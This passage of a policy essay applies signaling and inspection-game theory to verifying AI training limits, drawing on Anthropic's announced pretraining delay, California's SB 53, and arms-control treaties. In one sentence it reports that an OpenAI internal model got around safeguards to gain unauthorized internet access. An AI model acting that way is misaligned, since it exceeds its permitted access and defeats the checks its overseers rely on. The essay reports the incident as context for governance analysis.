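Quek's example of a reducible cost is the cost of building bomb shelters. A state pays for them in peacetime and gets some of the value back if it fights, because fewer of its people die. The shelters therefore signal a willingness to go to war. A signal of restraint needs a cost that falls if the sender holds back, such as A's deposit, which A recovers by keeping the limit.

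Some of CSET's examples are weak signals. The brief lists licensing requirements under sunk costs, but an expense that the law imposes on every developer can't show which of them would have paid it willingly. Accounting for chips is probably useful more for the information it gives others than for its expense. Research into how models work may help an opportunist build better products and so recover what it spent.

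### When the prize grows or the people change

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) ask how the United States could credibly promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other governments' survival. Other governments may fear such a threat, and some might attack first to prevent it. Patell and Guest identify two difficulties, power shift and type shift, that also apply to companies.

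A power shift occurs when AI makes the party that gave the promise much stronger. The promise must still hold then, when cheating may be worth far more and penalties may matter far less. In the two-developer game, suppose that secretly winning the race is worth 100 to an opportunist instead of 10. The opportunist now gains 97 from B's trust, and the deposit must exceed 94 to keep it honest. Patell and Guest point out that sums that look enormous today might look trivial to a country whose economy AI had transformed.

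Patell and Guest conclude that sunk and installment costs are poorly suited to showing restraint, since an aggressive state would pay them, wait until it was strong enough, and then attack. Tying hands works only if somebody is willing and able to punish a breach. Voters may not punish a leader for breaking a promise to a foreign rival if they benefit from it, and a company's shareholders could be just as forgiving. Other countries may be unable to punish a state that has become stronger than they are. Patell and Guest are more hopeful about reducible costs, such as assets that the United States would place in escrow and forfeit if it broke its promise, though they doubt that governments could make the sums large enough.

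The type shift problem is that a party's intentions can change. Models of signaling usually treat a party's type as fixed, but governments and companies replace their leaders, and leaders may want different things once great power is within reach. Suppose a signal proved beyond doubt that A's current management is restrained, but there is a 30 percent chance that an opportunist will be in charge by the time A must act. The chance that A will keep the limit is then 70 percent, below the 75 percent that B needs in the stag hunt, so B races.

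Patell and Guest's alternative is a foreclosure guarantee, a step that makes the forbidden act difficult or impossible. In the game, this deletes the row in which A breaks the limit. B can then ignore the size of the prize and the character of A's next chief executive. For states, the guarantee might be that a country's AI systems lack the capabilities needed to overpower others, or that they would refuse to use such capabilities even if their operators asked.

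Neither guarantee is possible today. Developers can't make their systems refuse reliably, and outsiders would have to confirm that the declared systems had the promised property and that no undeclared systems existed. A system that will not design weapons can still make discoveries that people turn into weapons. It may also help build a successor that lacks the guarantee. Patell and Guest consider making each system refuse to work on any such successor, but they warn that this would deliberately make AI harder to correct and could entrench bad principles as firmly as good ones.

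Making it impossible to break a training limit seems easier than ruling out every harmful use of a general ability, because breaking the limit requires one kind of large computation. Special hardware could one day block a training run above the limit, but Patell and Guest cite an estimate that the technology may need several years of development.

Their conclusions are most pessimistic when everyone is sure that the United States will gain an overwhelming advantage. In practice, rivals may need only modest reassurance, because they may doubt that such an advantage is possible, that the United States is on course for it, or that the United States would use it against them. If B thinks A is 70 percent likely to keep the limit, a weak signal that raises this to 76 percent is enough. The reassurance also needs to last only until the rivals expect to catch up, and regular contact can show whether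 intentions have changed in the meantime.

### How a sacrifice acquires a meaning

In all these examples, the audience knows what a given sacrifice means. *Beneficence Signaling in AI Development Dynamics* examines how an action acquires meaning. In its simplest model, a sender sees whether a coin has landed heads or tails and chooses one of two messages. A receiver then chooses one of two interpretations, and both get a reward if the interpretation is right. Neither message means anything at first. The players settle on a shared language by repeating what worked, or because others copy pairs who do well by understanding each other.

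When one message costs more to send than another, the players do best to save it for the rarer event. Suppose one developer in ten is unusually careful, announcing a pause costs 0.2, and staying silent costs nothing. The average cost is 0.02 if only careful developers announce pauses, but 0.18 if only ordinary developers do. Announcing a pause can therefore signal that a developer is careful, even if it costs both kinds of developer the same.

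This result depends on the sender and receiver wanting the same thing, so that neither has a motive to send the wrong message. For companies with something to gain, *Beneficence Signaling* also considers fakeability, meaning how easily a company can send a signal without doing what it stands for. It identifies a dilemma about cost, since a company can send a low-cost signal without changing its behavior, but a careful company that sends a costly one may fall behind its competitors. Once a signal brings rewards, companies also have a reason to produce it without the behavior it stands for. A training pause looks vulnerable to this, because a developer could describe an ordinary gap between two training runs as a safety measure.

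### Anthropic's six-week delay

On November 30, 2026, Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next generation of models by at least six weeks, from November to January. The company wanted time to protect the model's weights (the learned numbers that make up the model) from theft and to improve its alignment (how well it follows human intentions and values). According to Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, Anthropic will extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress by January. It has also paused general releases of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve, and is moving more than 100 people, including several of its most senior capabilities leads, to safety and security work.

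An opportunist in Anthropic's position would have lost the same six weeks. It would also have wanted better protection for its weights, since their theft would take away its lead. Better alignment would have been worth less to it than to a company that fears its own models, though still worth something, because customers like models that follow instructions. Transferring 100 people would have hurt an opportunist more, unless it planned to move them back. These differences favor the restrained type, but it is hard to believe that they make the whole package more than twice as burdensome for an opportunist as for the restrained type, which separation in the two-developer game requires.

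The delay may not even have been costly on balance. *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Anthropic's shares rose roughly 7 percent when the market opened after the announcement. This was 11 days after a stock market debut that raised $81 billion, according to *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (Ortutay, 2026). The rise may have had other causes, because rumors of an Anthropic breakthrough in defeating encryption had spread over the weekend. But if investors did reward the delay, they would also have rewarded an opportunist for making the same decision.

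The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modeled how the delay affects the pace of AI. Its median estimate, given in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026), is that the delay pushes back dangerous capabilities by only 2 to 3 days, which the group thinks is slightly too low. The effect is small because Anthropic stopped one training run but not its research. This estimate covers the benefit to the public and leaves out what Anthropic gives up. A company that releases its next product six weeks late could lose a good deal of revenue even if the frontier of AI hardly moves.

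Anthropic also promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it for research on making later models more capable. This is an installment cost, which the company bears again with each new model. Lifland expects that if Anthropic kept this up as AI took over more of the research, it would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) used the same group's model and found that a 14-day wait would delay superintelligence by 37 days. The effect is limited because researchers can keep using the previous model, which is only slightly worse. Unlike a single pause, repeated waits would reveal whether new management had abandoned the commitment, provided that someone outside the company could observe them.

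Anthropic's defenders can point out that it acted without being forced to. Lotz (2026) recalls in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* that OpenAI also delayed training in September, after an internal model had got around safeguards to gain unauthorized internet access. Almost any company would stop after such an incident, so stopping reveals little about how committed the company is to safety. Amodei said that no incident, or credible concern about one, had prompted Anthropic's delay. He also called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

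Anthropic has made other such choices besides the delay. Amodei writes that the company has often given up revenue or large parts of its lead for the sake of its mission. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) reports that one of his examples is Anthropic holding back its Mythos model for four months. Several weak signals can add up to a strong one. Suppose B initially thinks A is equally likely to be restrained or an opportunist, and that a restrained developer would make a given sacrifice 60 percent of the time and an opportunist 40 percent. One sacrifice raises B's confidence that A is restrained only to 60 percent, but three independent ones raise it to 77 percent, just enough for B to keep the limit.

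B would also have to count the company's other choices, because a company's list of its own sacrifices is selective disclosure even if every item is true. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) judges that Anthropic sometimes does the right thing at a near-term cost and sometimes doesn't, and that circumstances sometimes force its choice in ways that are not obvious.

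Skeptics doubt that the delay is a sacrifice. One reader of StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), a LessWrong post, asked whether Anthropic had simply finished one round of pretraining and would now use its computing power for later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Häggström, a mathematician, thinks the 14-day wait is far too short. *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) compares it to slowing from 90 kilometers an hour to 85 while driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon.

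More troublingly, the delay could be real but still fit an ambition to win. *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* (CA23, 2026), published the day before the announcement, argued that Anthropic's conduct reveals a plan to race to the most capable AI it thinks it can control, use its lead for alignment research, and then race on to the end. A company with this plan would pause at about the same point as one ready to accept a shared limit. The pause would be sincere in both cases, but it would not help a rival tell the two companies apart.

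The delay, viewed as a sunk cost, is therefore fairly weak evidence of restraint. It works better as a way of tying hands. Amodei gave a date and a reason in public, and hundreds of employees must know whether they are true. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post expected someone to blow the whistle if the company were secretly racing ahead. A third thought that Amodei wouldn't throw away so much trust for a minor gain, except perhaps in the last few months before superintelligence. That exception is the power shift problem, and it covers the period when a broken promise would do the most harm.

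Anthropic could have made a more binding commitment by publishing, before training begins, the standard that the next model must meet. Instead, the company decides for itself in January whether it is satisfied. Its embedded evaluators might be able to check that decision, but only against a written standard.

### Making false statements expensive

A costly signal has to be more expensive for a dishonest company than for an honest one. A fine for lying meets this condition because an honest company doesn't pay it. In Kartik's model of reluctant liars, a developer facing such a fine understates its risk less. The fine also gives the regulator a reason to believe a statement that would otherwise be cheap talk.

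The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) is a law of this kind. It bars developers of frontier models from making a "materially false or misleading" statement about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For developers with yearly revenue above $500 million, it also covers statements about whether they comply with their own safety frameworks. The act exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so it would not penalize a developer that was sincerely and reasonably wrong about its test environment. Amodei's statement that no incident prompted the delay is arguably about how Anthropic manages catastrophic risk, so the act may already penalize it if it is untrue.

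The act also covers some promises. Under the California Legislature's *Business and Professions Code section 22757.12*, a large developer must "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its safety framework. The developer chooses most of the framework's content but can face a penalty for not following it. A developer that wrote a training limit into its framework would be tying its hands by law, though rather loosely, because it may change the framework if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The act does more to make a company describe its current policy truthfully than to make it keep that policy.

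It also rewards vague drafting. Fortune (2026) reported in February that the Midas Project, a watchdog group, had accused OpenAI of releasing a model with high cybersecurity risk without the safeguards against misbehavior that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the group had misread the framework but conceded that the wording was "ambiguous". A precise promise reassures others more than a vague one, but a company's lawyers will like it less because it is easier to show that the company broke it.

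Lawyers may prefer silence too, since a company can't make a false statement about a risk it never mentions. SB 53 limits this by making some disclosures compulsory, so a company that stays silent about a critical safety incident breaks the law. According to the law firm Mayer Brown (2025), the company's report must give the date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies, and whether it involved internal use of a model.

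The penalties are small compared with the money at stake. California's attorney general can seek at most $1 million per violation, while Anthropic raised about $81 billion in its stock market debut. If a false statement is worth $100 million to a developer, a single $1 million fine would not deter it, even if the state were certain to find out. Fines for several violations would add up, and a public finding that a company had lied about safety might hurt it more than the fine.

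Other laws can impose larger losses. Investors in a listed company can sue over materially false statements, and the further the share price falls, the more they can claim. But a lie that hides a danger to outsiders might not hurt shareholders much. Victims could sue for the harm itself, and both Amodei and Mowshowitz want new AI rules to preserve that right, though both think liability alone is not enough. A catastrophe could do far more damage than a company's total assets could cover, and the company can lose no more than those assets.

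These penalties apply only if someone finds out that the statement was false, and the records that would prove it are usually inside the company. A dishonest executive is therefore deterred only to the extent that he or she fears an employee will come forward, so SB 53 protects certain employees who do. According to *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does*, they may go to the attorney general or a federal authority if they have reasonable cause to believe that the developer has violated the act or that its activities pose a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe.

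## How much inspection does it take to deter a false report?

A regulator can't count on a whistleblower to expose a lie, but it can decide how often to send inspectors. Researchers have studied since the 1960s how much inspection it takes to make lying not worth the risk, and arms-control treaties provide some tests of their answers.

### The deterrence condition

Suppose the two developers that agreed on a training limit must also report the size of their largest training run every quarter. A developer that breaks the limit then has to lie, because a truthful report would end the agreement. If B keeps the limit, A gets 6 by keeping it too and 10 by breaking it and lying. Let p be the detection probability, the chance that inspectors find a violation given that it has happened, and let F be the penalty that follows. A liar can expect 10 − pF, so A does at least as well by being honest when

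10 − pF ≤ 6, which means pF ≥ 4.

If inspectors find one violation in four, the penalty must be at least 16. The deposit of 5 in the earlier example was large enough only because every breach was detected. Likewise, deterring a lie worth $100 million requires a penalty of $400 million if the detection probability is 25 percent, and $2 billion if it is 5 percent.

Executives face the same odds whether they think the limit is silly or vital. Conscience can still help a little. If guilt about lying would cancel out 1 of the 4 that A's executives would gain, pF needs to be only 3, so a penalty of 12 is enough when p is 0.25.

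### When the test is wrong

Inspectors also make mistakes. Suppose they wrongly accuse an honest developer with probability q. An honest A can then expect 6 − qF and a dishonest one 10 − pF, so the condition becomes

(p − q)F ≥ 4.

With p at 0.25 and q at 0.05, the penalty must rise from 16 to 20, and an honest developer loses 1 on average to false accusations. With q at 0.15, the penalty must be 40, and the honest developer loses 6, which is everything it gained from the agreement. Once q is above about 0.11, both developers would prefer an open race, which gives them 3 each. If q is as high as p, no penalty can deter a false report, because honest developers are accused as often as dishonest ones.

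These figures are for a penalty paid to a government. If the developers paid it to each other instead, the payments from false accusations would cancel out on average, but each developer would profit from getting the other convicted.

The book chapter *Inspector Leadership* points out that both sides want to avoid false alarms, and that the inspected party obeys the rules in the vast majority of cases. When cheating is this rare, most accusations can be false even if the error rate is low. Suppose one developer in a hundred cheats, and an inspection has a probability p = 0.25 of catching a cheater and q = 0.05 of wrongly accusing an honest developer. Fewer than 5 percent of accusations would then be correct.

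Inspectors can add a second, independent test and penalize only developers that fail both. They then catch 6.25 percent of violators and wrongly accuse 0.25 percent of honest developers. The penalty must rise to about 67 to deter false reports, but an honest developer loses only about 0.17 on average. Requiring confirmation therefore protects honest developers without weakening deterrence, provided large penalties are possible. If the law caps the penalty at 20, that would be too small to deter false reports once confirmation is required.

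### When inspectors can choose

So far p has been a fixed number. In practice, an inspector decides whether to visit, and visits cost money. Suppose a visit costs the inspector 1 and always reveals any violation. The inspector loses 8 from an undetected violation but only 3 from a detected one, because the inspector can halt the training run before it does all its damage. Detection therefore reduces the loss by 5. The fine is 16. The table gives the inspector's payoff first and the developer's second.

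| | Developer keeps the limit | Developer breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Inspector visits | −1, 6 | −4, −6 |
| Inspector stays away | 0, 6 | −8, 10 |

No pair of fixed choices is stable here. A developer that expects a visit will comply, but an inspector that expects compliance will stay away, and then the developer will cheat. In the only equilibrium, each side chooses at random, with odds that leave the other indifferent between its two options. The developer is indifferent when 10 − 16i = 6, where i is the chance of a visit, so the inspector visits a quarter of the time. The inspector is indifferent when 5v = 1, where v is the chance of a violation, so the developer cheats a fifth of the time.

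If the fine doubles to 32, the developer is indifferent when the inspector visits only one time in eight, so visits fall by half. The violation rate stays at a fifth, because it depends only on what a visit costs the inspector and what a catch is worth. Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, proved this for a general game between police and drivers. He called the mistake of treating a rational opponent like the weather the "Robinson Crusoe fallacy". Unlike the weather, the police may patrol less when they think a heavy fine is making drivers obey the law.

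Rewards for honesty fail in the same way. If honest developers received a bonus of 2, the inspector would visit half as often and the developer would cheat as often as before. Cheaper inspection does reduce cheating. If a visit cost 0.5 instead of 1, the violation rate would fall from a fifth to a tenth.

Tsebelis accepts that a larger penalty may well reduce violations in the short run, before the police adjust. The short run may matter most in an industry where the leading models change every few months. The result also requires an inspector that is free to inspect less. If the law requires an agency to make a set number of visits, p is fixed again and a larger fine deters in the ordinary way. Other theorists have modeled the same game and reached different conclusions about penalties. In *Penalty and Crime*, Tsebelis (1993) defended his result against them with two further models and some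 empirical evidence.

Laboratory experiments support part of the theory. A 2009 experiment by Rauhut confirmed that harsher punishment reduces inspections but not crime. In *Stronger inspection incentives, less crime?* (2015), Rauhut varied the inspectors' rewards instead. He divided 200 people into "citizens", who could steal from one another, and "inspectors", who could pay to catch thieves. Stronger rewards for inspectors reduced theft, as the theory predicts, but also increased inspections, which it doesn't predict. People therefore responded to their own incentives more directly than perfectly strategic players would.

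In *Opening the Black Box*, Friehe, Hippel and Langenbach (2026) found something closer to the opposite of Tsebelis's prediction. In groups of three, one participant could take 1,500 points meant for the German Red Cross. Another, the enforcer, chose the chance of detection, from 25 to 85 percent, and paid more for a higher chance. The potential taker knew the fine but not the chance of detection. When somebody had chosen the fine deliberately, enforcers chose higher chances of detection when fines were higher. They played only once, so they could not learn from experience that a heavy fine might let them choose a lower chance.

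The would-be takers didn't notice the connection, and guessed roughly the same chance of detection whatever the fine. A selfish participant facing a fine of 700 should take the money unless the chance of detection is above 68 percent, so a wrong guess could easily change the decision. A regulator that raises its fines and doubles its inspections without announcing it may therefore deter few more people through the extra inspections, and would do better to publish the inspection rate.

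### Binding the inspector

Publishing the rate also lowers the inspector's average loss. Suppose the inspector commits to visiting 26 percent of the time. The developer then expects 10 − 0.26 × 16 = 5.84 from cheating and 6 from complying, so it always complies. The inspector's average loss falls from 1.6 to 0.26, although it visits only slightly more often than before. Game theorists call this kind of commitment inspector leadership. *Recursive Inspection Games* (von Stengel, 2014) traces the idea to a 1966 paper by Maschler.

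The inspector must be unable to back out of its commitment, because once the developer always complies, every inspection finds nothing, and an inspector free to change its mind would stop paying for inspections. Von Stengel describes the commitment as a "roulette wheel" whose odds the other side can verify. A legislature could have a similar effect by writing the inspection rate into law and funding it. *Inspection games* (Avenhaus, von Stengel and Zamir, 2002) surveys uses of this theory from arms control to auditing. When false alarms are possible, the inspector also has to commit in advance to how suspicious a result must be before it raises the alarm. *Statistical Criteria for Sequential Inspector-Leadership Games* (Avenhaus and Okada, 1992) found that the inspected party still obeys the rules under reasonable assumptions.

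Von Stengel studies an inspector with a limited number of visits, which the other side can count. Suppose the agency can make only one visit a year and the developer could break the limit in any quarter. With the payoffs above, his formula has the agency visit in the first quarter with probability 1/7. If it hasn't yet visited, it visits in the second quarter with probability 1/6, in the third with probability 1/5, and in the fourth for certain. The developer complies until the visit and then breaks the limit in any remaining quarters, of which there is at least one in three years out of seven.

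The agency could avoid this by making a fresh draw every quarter, with a 25 percent chance of a visit (or very slightly more) each time. This also averages one visit a year, but the developer faces a possible visit every quarter. The drawback is that the agency might have to pay for four visits in one year.

### Choosing what to check, and whom to bind

An inspector can also save money by deciding whether to check based on what was reported. Townsend (1979), in *Optimal Contracts and Competitive Markets with Costly State Verification*, considered people whose income others can observe only by paying to verify it. His model offers one explanation for ordinary debt. Suppose a firm's income is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, and it owes a lender 40. If the firm pays the 40, the lender doesn't check its income. If the firm says it can't pay, the lender checks the books and takes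 all the income the firm has. A firm with an income of 70 gains nothing by claiming 20, because the lender would then check. The lender gets honest reports while checking only 40 percent of the time.

A regulator could copy this by applying a strict rule to every developer by default and inspecting only those that claim their models are safe enough for a lighter rule. It would then need to check only claims that benefit the developer making them. It would still have to make sure that developers under the strict rule obeyed it, and watch for companies that exaggerate danger to burden their rivals.

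Duncan and Nolan argue that contracts in which investors share in a firm's results are better when audits are accurate, but that simple debt is often better when audits might lead to wrongful penalties. A regulator with unreliable tests might likewise prefer a simple rule that seldom depends on them.

Another way to limit wrongful or excessive penalties is to impose them only on developers that have agreed to them. *Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) takes this approach in an evolutionary model of a race to dominate a field through AI.

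In a simplified race between two developers, cutting corners makes a developer 1.5 times as productive but, with probability r, leads to an accident that wipes out its gains. Two careful developers earn 1 each, and two careless ones earn 1.5(1 − r) each on average. When r is below 1/3, both do better if both are careless, so a blanket penalty on risk-taking would hold back useful work. When r is higher, both would do better if both were careful, but each may still be tempted to get ahead by cutting corners.

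The paper's solution is to let developers choose whether to sign a binding agreement to act safely, and to sanction only signatories that break it. In the model, this led to socially beneficial outcomes in every short-race scenario, whether other developers or an institution imposed the sanctions.

The two-developer game suggests why even an opportunist might sign. B can see whether A has signed and will race if A hasn't, so A gets 3 by refusing and 6 by signing and complying. Once it has signed, A will comply if pF is at least 4. The agreement is voluntary, but it still depends on inspectors who can find violations. A larger problem is that most of the harm from an accident could fall on outsiders, so the developers might be content to race at a level of risk the public would not accept.

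### Treaties that relied on trust

No court can impose a penalty of 16 on states that sign arms treaties. When one side catches the other cheating, it can usually only withdraw its cooperation, rearm, or attack. In the two-developer game, a developer that cheats loses 3 each quarter after the agreement ends, so its losses take more than five quarters to equal a penalty of 16. Deterring cheating with penalties this weak requires a high probability of detection.

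The Biological Weapons Convention, which came into force in 1975, bans the development, production and stockpiling of biological weapons but provides for no inspections. A state that suspects another of a violation can complain to the United Nations Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto.

The Soviet Union was one of the treaty's three depositary governments, which keep its official records. But in the 1970s it expanded its biological weapons program behind a supposedly civilian organization called Biopreparat, and the program eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979, anthrax from a military facility in Sverdlovsk killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat, and Moscow admitted the military cause only in 1992. Western governments learned the scale of the program mainly from defectors, the first of whom left in 1989.

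Mistrust may have helped to keep the program going. Alibek, Biopreparat's former deputy head, recalled in *Biohazard* (1999) that he had believed the United States had a program too, although it had renounced biological weapons in 1969. With no inspectors on either side, it was hard to tell an honest renunciation from a false one.

This case shows that signing a treaty was not enough to stop a determined cheat. Inspections might not have stopped it either, since a weapons laboratory can look very much like a vaccine plant. Later negotiations over an inspection system broke down in 2001, when the United States rejected the draft, arguing that the system would miss violations while exposing biodefense work and commercial secrets.

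### Inspectors in the wrong buildings

Before 1991, the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly checked the nuclear material that Iraq had declared under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and its inspectors found nothing seriously wrong. Meanwhile, Iraq was trying to enrich uranium for a bomb in buildings it had not declared, some of them at the same site the inspectors were visiting. The world learned how far the program had advanced only after Iraq lost the Gulf War.

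A violator chooses where to cheat, so deterrence depends on the probability of detection in the least-watched place. Suppose cheating gains the violator 4 units, and inspectors find 90 percent of violations at declared sites and 5 percent elsewhere. A penalty of about 4.4 units would deter cheating at the declared sites, but the violator would move elsewhere, where deterrence would take a penalty of 80 units no matter how often inspectors visited the declared sites.

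The IAEA responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, a voluntary agreement under which states declare much more of their nuclear activity. Inspectors can also visit places outside the declared sites at short notice and take environmental samples, which can reveal traces of enrichment. This raises the probability of detection in the places where Iraq had been least likely to be caught, but a state that means to cheat may refuse to sign or later stop cooperating. Iran, for example, stopped applying the protocol in 2021.

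### Two governments that said they had disarmed

In March 1993 President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had built six nuclear bombs and dismantled them before joining the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1991. His government invited the IAEA to check. Inspectors visited former weapons sites, interviewed staff, and compared years of operating records from the enrichment plant with the uranium that remained. They found no sign that South Africa had kept anything back, and other governments accepted the result.

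South Africa was not especially candid. When it joined the treaty, it declared its nuclear material but didn't mention having once made bombs from it, and it destroyed many of the weapons documents before de Klerk's announcement. The inspectors' confidence rested on physical evidence and production records that would have been hard to fake, much more than on his word.

Iraq's denials ten years later were also largely true. In December 2002 it gave the United Nations a declaration of about 12,000 pages stating that it had no banned weapons. International inspectors, who had returned the month before, found no active program, but the United States invaded in March 2003. According to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019), Iraq had suspended its programs by 1996 but planned to resume them once sanctions ended.

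Iraq had given others good reason to doubt it. Coe and Vaynman note that it hid most of its biological program for years after the Gulf War, until Saddam Hussein's son-in-law defected over a family quarrel. American intelligence agencies knew Iraq was good at concealment, so a lack of evidence didn't reassure them. In 2002 they judged, almost entirely on presumption, that it was still pursuing weapons.

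This presumption was defensible in itself. Suppose an observer is 80 percent sure that a state has hidden weapons and thinks inspectors would find them 30 percent of the time. If inspectors find nothing, the observer should still be about 74 percent sure. If inspectors would find the weapons 90 percent of the time, the same result should leave the observer only about 29 percent sure. An honest state with a bad record therefore needs much more intrusive inspection than its own conduct would justify, and Iraq repeatedly refused such inspection.

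### When inspection reveals too much

American officials took Iraq's obstruction as a sign of guilt. Unravelling depends on the same inference, that a party with nothing to hide should allow inspection. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Koblentz, argue that Iraq was instead protecting Saddam. The United States was trying to help his opponents overthrow him, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. His palaces were large enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them, and the office responsible for concealing weapons was also in charge of his personal security. Full inspection would have cleared Iraq, but it would also have shown its enemies how to kill him.

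Coe and Vaynman build a general theory from this conflict. An agreement has to be transparent enough for one side to detect cheating by the other, and secure enough that the inspecting side won't use what it learns to attack or outcompete the other. More inspection increases transparency but can reduce security. An agreement is possible only if some level of inspection satisfies both requirements.

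For example, suppose the largest penalty available in the two-developer game is 8, so inspectors must detect a violation with a probability p of at least 0.5. Suppose B also learns something about A's training methods through the inspections. If B openly left the agreement and used what it had learned to race, it would get 3 + 5p instead of the usual 3. Staying in gives B 6, which is at least as good as long as p is no more than 0.6. Any detection probability from 0.5 to 0.6 therefore meets both conditions.

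If A's secrets are twice as valuable to B, leaving is worth 3 + 10p, and B will stay only if p is at most 0.3. That is too little inspection to keep A honest, so there is no agreement, even though both developers would be better off with one. They could reach one by raising the penalty to at least 13.4 or by finding a kind of inspection that reveals less.

In Coe and Vaynman's model, if inspection revealed nothing except whether the other side was cheating, the two sides would always reach a deal, however tempting it was to cheat. Coe and Vaynman conclude that without the conflict between transparency and security, Iraq would have accepted full inspection and the war would not have happened. This seems too confident, because removing Saddam had been official American policy since 1998, and the administration might not have been satisfied with proof that his weapons were gone.

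The theory fits other cases better. Between the world wars, the great powers agreed to limit large warships but not armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build in an open shipyard, where spies and newspapers could see it. Civilian aircraft factories could switch to bombers, so limits on air power would have required inspectors inside the factories. Britain opposed inspections partly because they would have revealed its shortage of supplies, which the First Lord of the Admiralty called the "bareness of the cupboard".

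Better technology sometimes changed the outcome of arms talks during the Cold War. Negotiations to freeze missile numbers failed in 1964, but similar talks produced the first Strategic Arms Limitation agreements in 1972. Coe and Vaynman attribute the difference to spy satellites, which made it possible to count missiles in fixed silos without on-site inspections.

Satellites could not reliably track the smaller missiles covered by the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty, because mobile launchers could move at night. The United States first proposed inspections at any time and in any place, then realized that it couldn't accept them itself, since Soviet inspectors would see its stealth technology and industrial processes. The negotiators instead agreed to give inspectors close access to one missile factory, where a sensor could show whether a missile leaving the plant was of a banned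 type without revealing the design of the permitted ones. Both sides knew that this would miss some violations but judged it good enough, and they signed the treaty in 1987.

The Soviet leadership also decided that it had less to lose from inspection than it had thought. It concluded that the military's objections had more to do with hiding waste and incompetence than with protecting Soviet power. Claims that inspection would endanger security can also be misrepresentations, and outsiders find them as hard to test as an AI company's claims about what its trade secrets are worth.

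Inspections can also work well for years and then end before the treaty does. The INF inspections stopped in 2001, as the treaty had planned. The United States later accused Russia of testing and deploying a banned missile, and withdrew from the treaty in 2019. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control* describes the treaty as abandoned and notes that in 2023 Russia also suspended its part in the transparency arrangements of New START, which limited long-range nuclear weapons.

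Coe and Vaynman's evidence comes partly from officials who had reasons to exaggerate the danger of inspection, and their critics give more weight to domestic politics. Coe and Vaynman reply that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because inspections strict enough to reassure them would expose too much. The INF case supports their argument, because both sides agreed to inspection after reassessing the risks. It also suggests that these risks depend partly on how inspections are designed.

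AI looks like one of the harder cases. Vaynman and Volpe (2023) argue in *Dual Use Deception* that arms control agreements are difficult when a technology's civilian and military uses look alike and when it is spread throughout the economy and the armed forces. The same chips can train a forbidden model or serve ordinary customers, and inspecting their workloads closely may expose a company's most valuable methods. Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call the conflict between transparency and security the "central political challenge" for some of the international AI agreements they examine.

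One possible way around it is a third party that sees everything but reports only whether the rules have been kept. Each side must then trust the third party to report violations honestly and to keep out the other side's spies. Iraq had reason to doubt that a third party would keep spies out, since the CIA infiltrated the United Nations inspections there.

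## What about AI development can be verified today?

To train a frontier model in secret, a company would have to hide thousands of specialized chips, which come from a narrow supply chain, and its use of enough electricity for a town. A plan to break an agreement later leaves almost no evidence. Most promises in AI safety negotiations fall somewhere between these two cases in how easily they can be verified.

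In *Finding Ways to Credibly Signal the Benignness of AI Development and Deployment*, policy researcher Brundage describes what outsiders would ideally know about an AI developer. They should have high confidence that it won't cause a catastrophe by accident, or enable one through misuse or theft of its technology. They should be able to rely on its statements about risks and how people use its systems. They should also know that it isn't planning to harm anyone, and that if this changed, they would see signs early enough to act. Writing before the 2024 US election, Brundage thought that no testing of models before release had come close to this standard. AI has too many uses for anyone to certify them all, and the evidence may expose trade secrets or private data.

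### From chips to intentions

The table ranks commitments from the easiest for outsiders to check to the hardest.

| Commitment | Best evidence | What outsiders must still trust |
|---|---|---|
| Keep declared chips in declared places | Counts and cameras | That there are no undeclared chips |
| Stay under a limit on computing power | Chip counts and computing logs | That the logs describe what the chips did |
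| Run certain safety tests | Outsiders run the tests themselves | That they have the right model and that it did its best |
| Train a model only as declared | Training records, partly re-run | That the records are complete |
| Protect models from theft | Audits and trial break-ins | That a better attacker would also fail |
| Avoid certain research | Interviews and spending on computing | That nobody did it quietly |
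| Build an aligned model, or mean well | Behavior in tests and past conduct | Nearly everything |

Physical objects are the easiest part of AI development to verify, and ideas are among the hardest. In a 2025 report from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, Harack and colleagues concentrate on chips because verifiable controls are easier to put on chips than on data or algorithms. A better training algorithm might fit on a page, and a researcher could memorize it and take it to another company.

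Security ranks low because testing can reveal weaknesses but can't rule them out. If a hired team fails to break into a developer's systems, a foreign intelligence service might still succeed. Many safety promises have the same problem because they are negative claims, such as a promise that no secret training run exists.

Harack and colleagues judged that governments could already verify an agreement to pool resources for a shared project. Governments could also verify the sharing of chips or knowledge about risks, if the sender could tolerate possible misuse. In the researchers' view, governments could not yet verify rules about what data centers compute, such as a limit on training, but could do so after five years of serious effort. Even then, governments could verify the behavior of AI-enabled weapons only to a limited extent.

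These judgments apply to a difficult case, in which Harack and colleagues assume that states can spread training across many small data centers, that algorithms improve quickly, and that the rules must cover secret military work. Verification is easier between two companies in one country, because a court can order them to produce records and punish them for forging any.

### Counting chips

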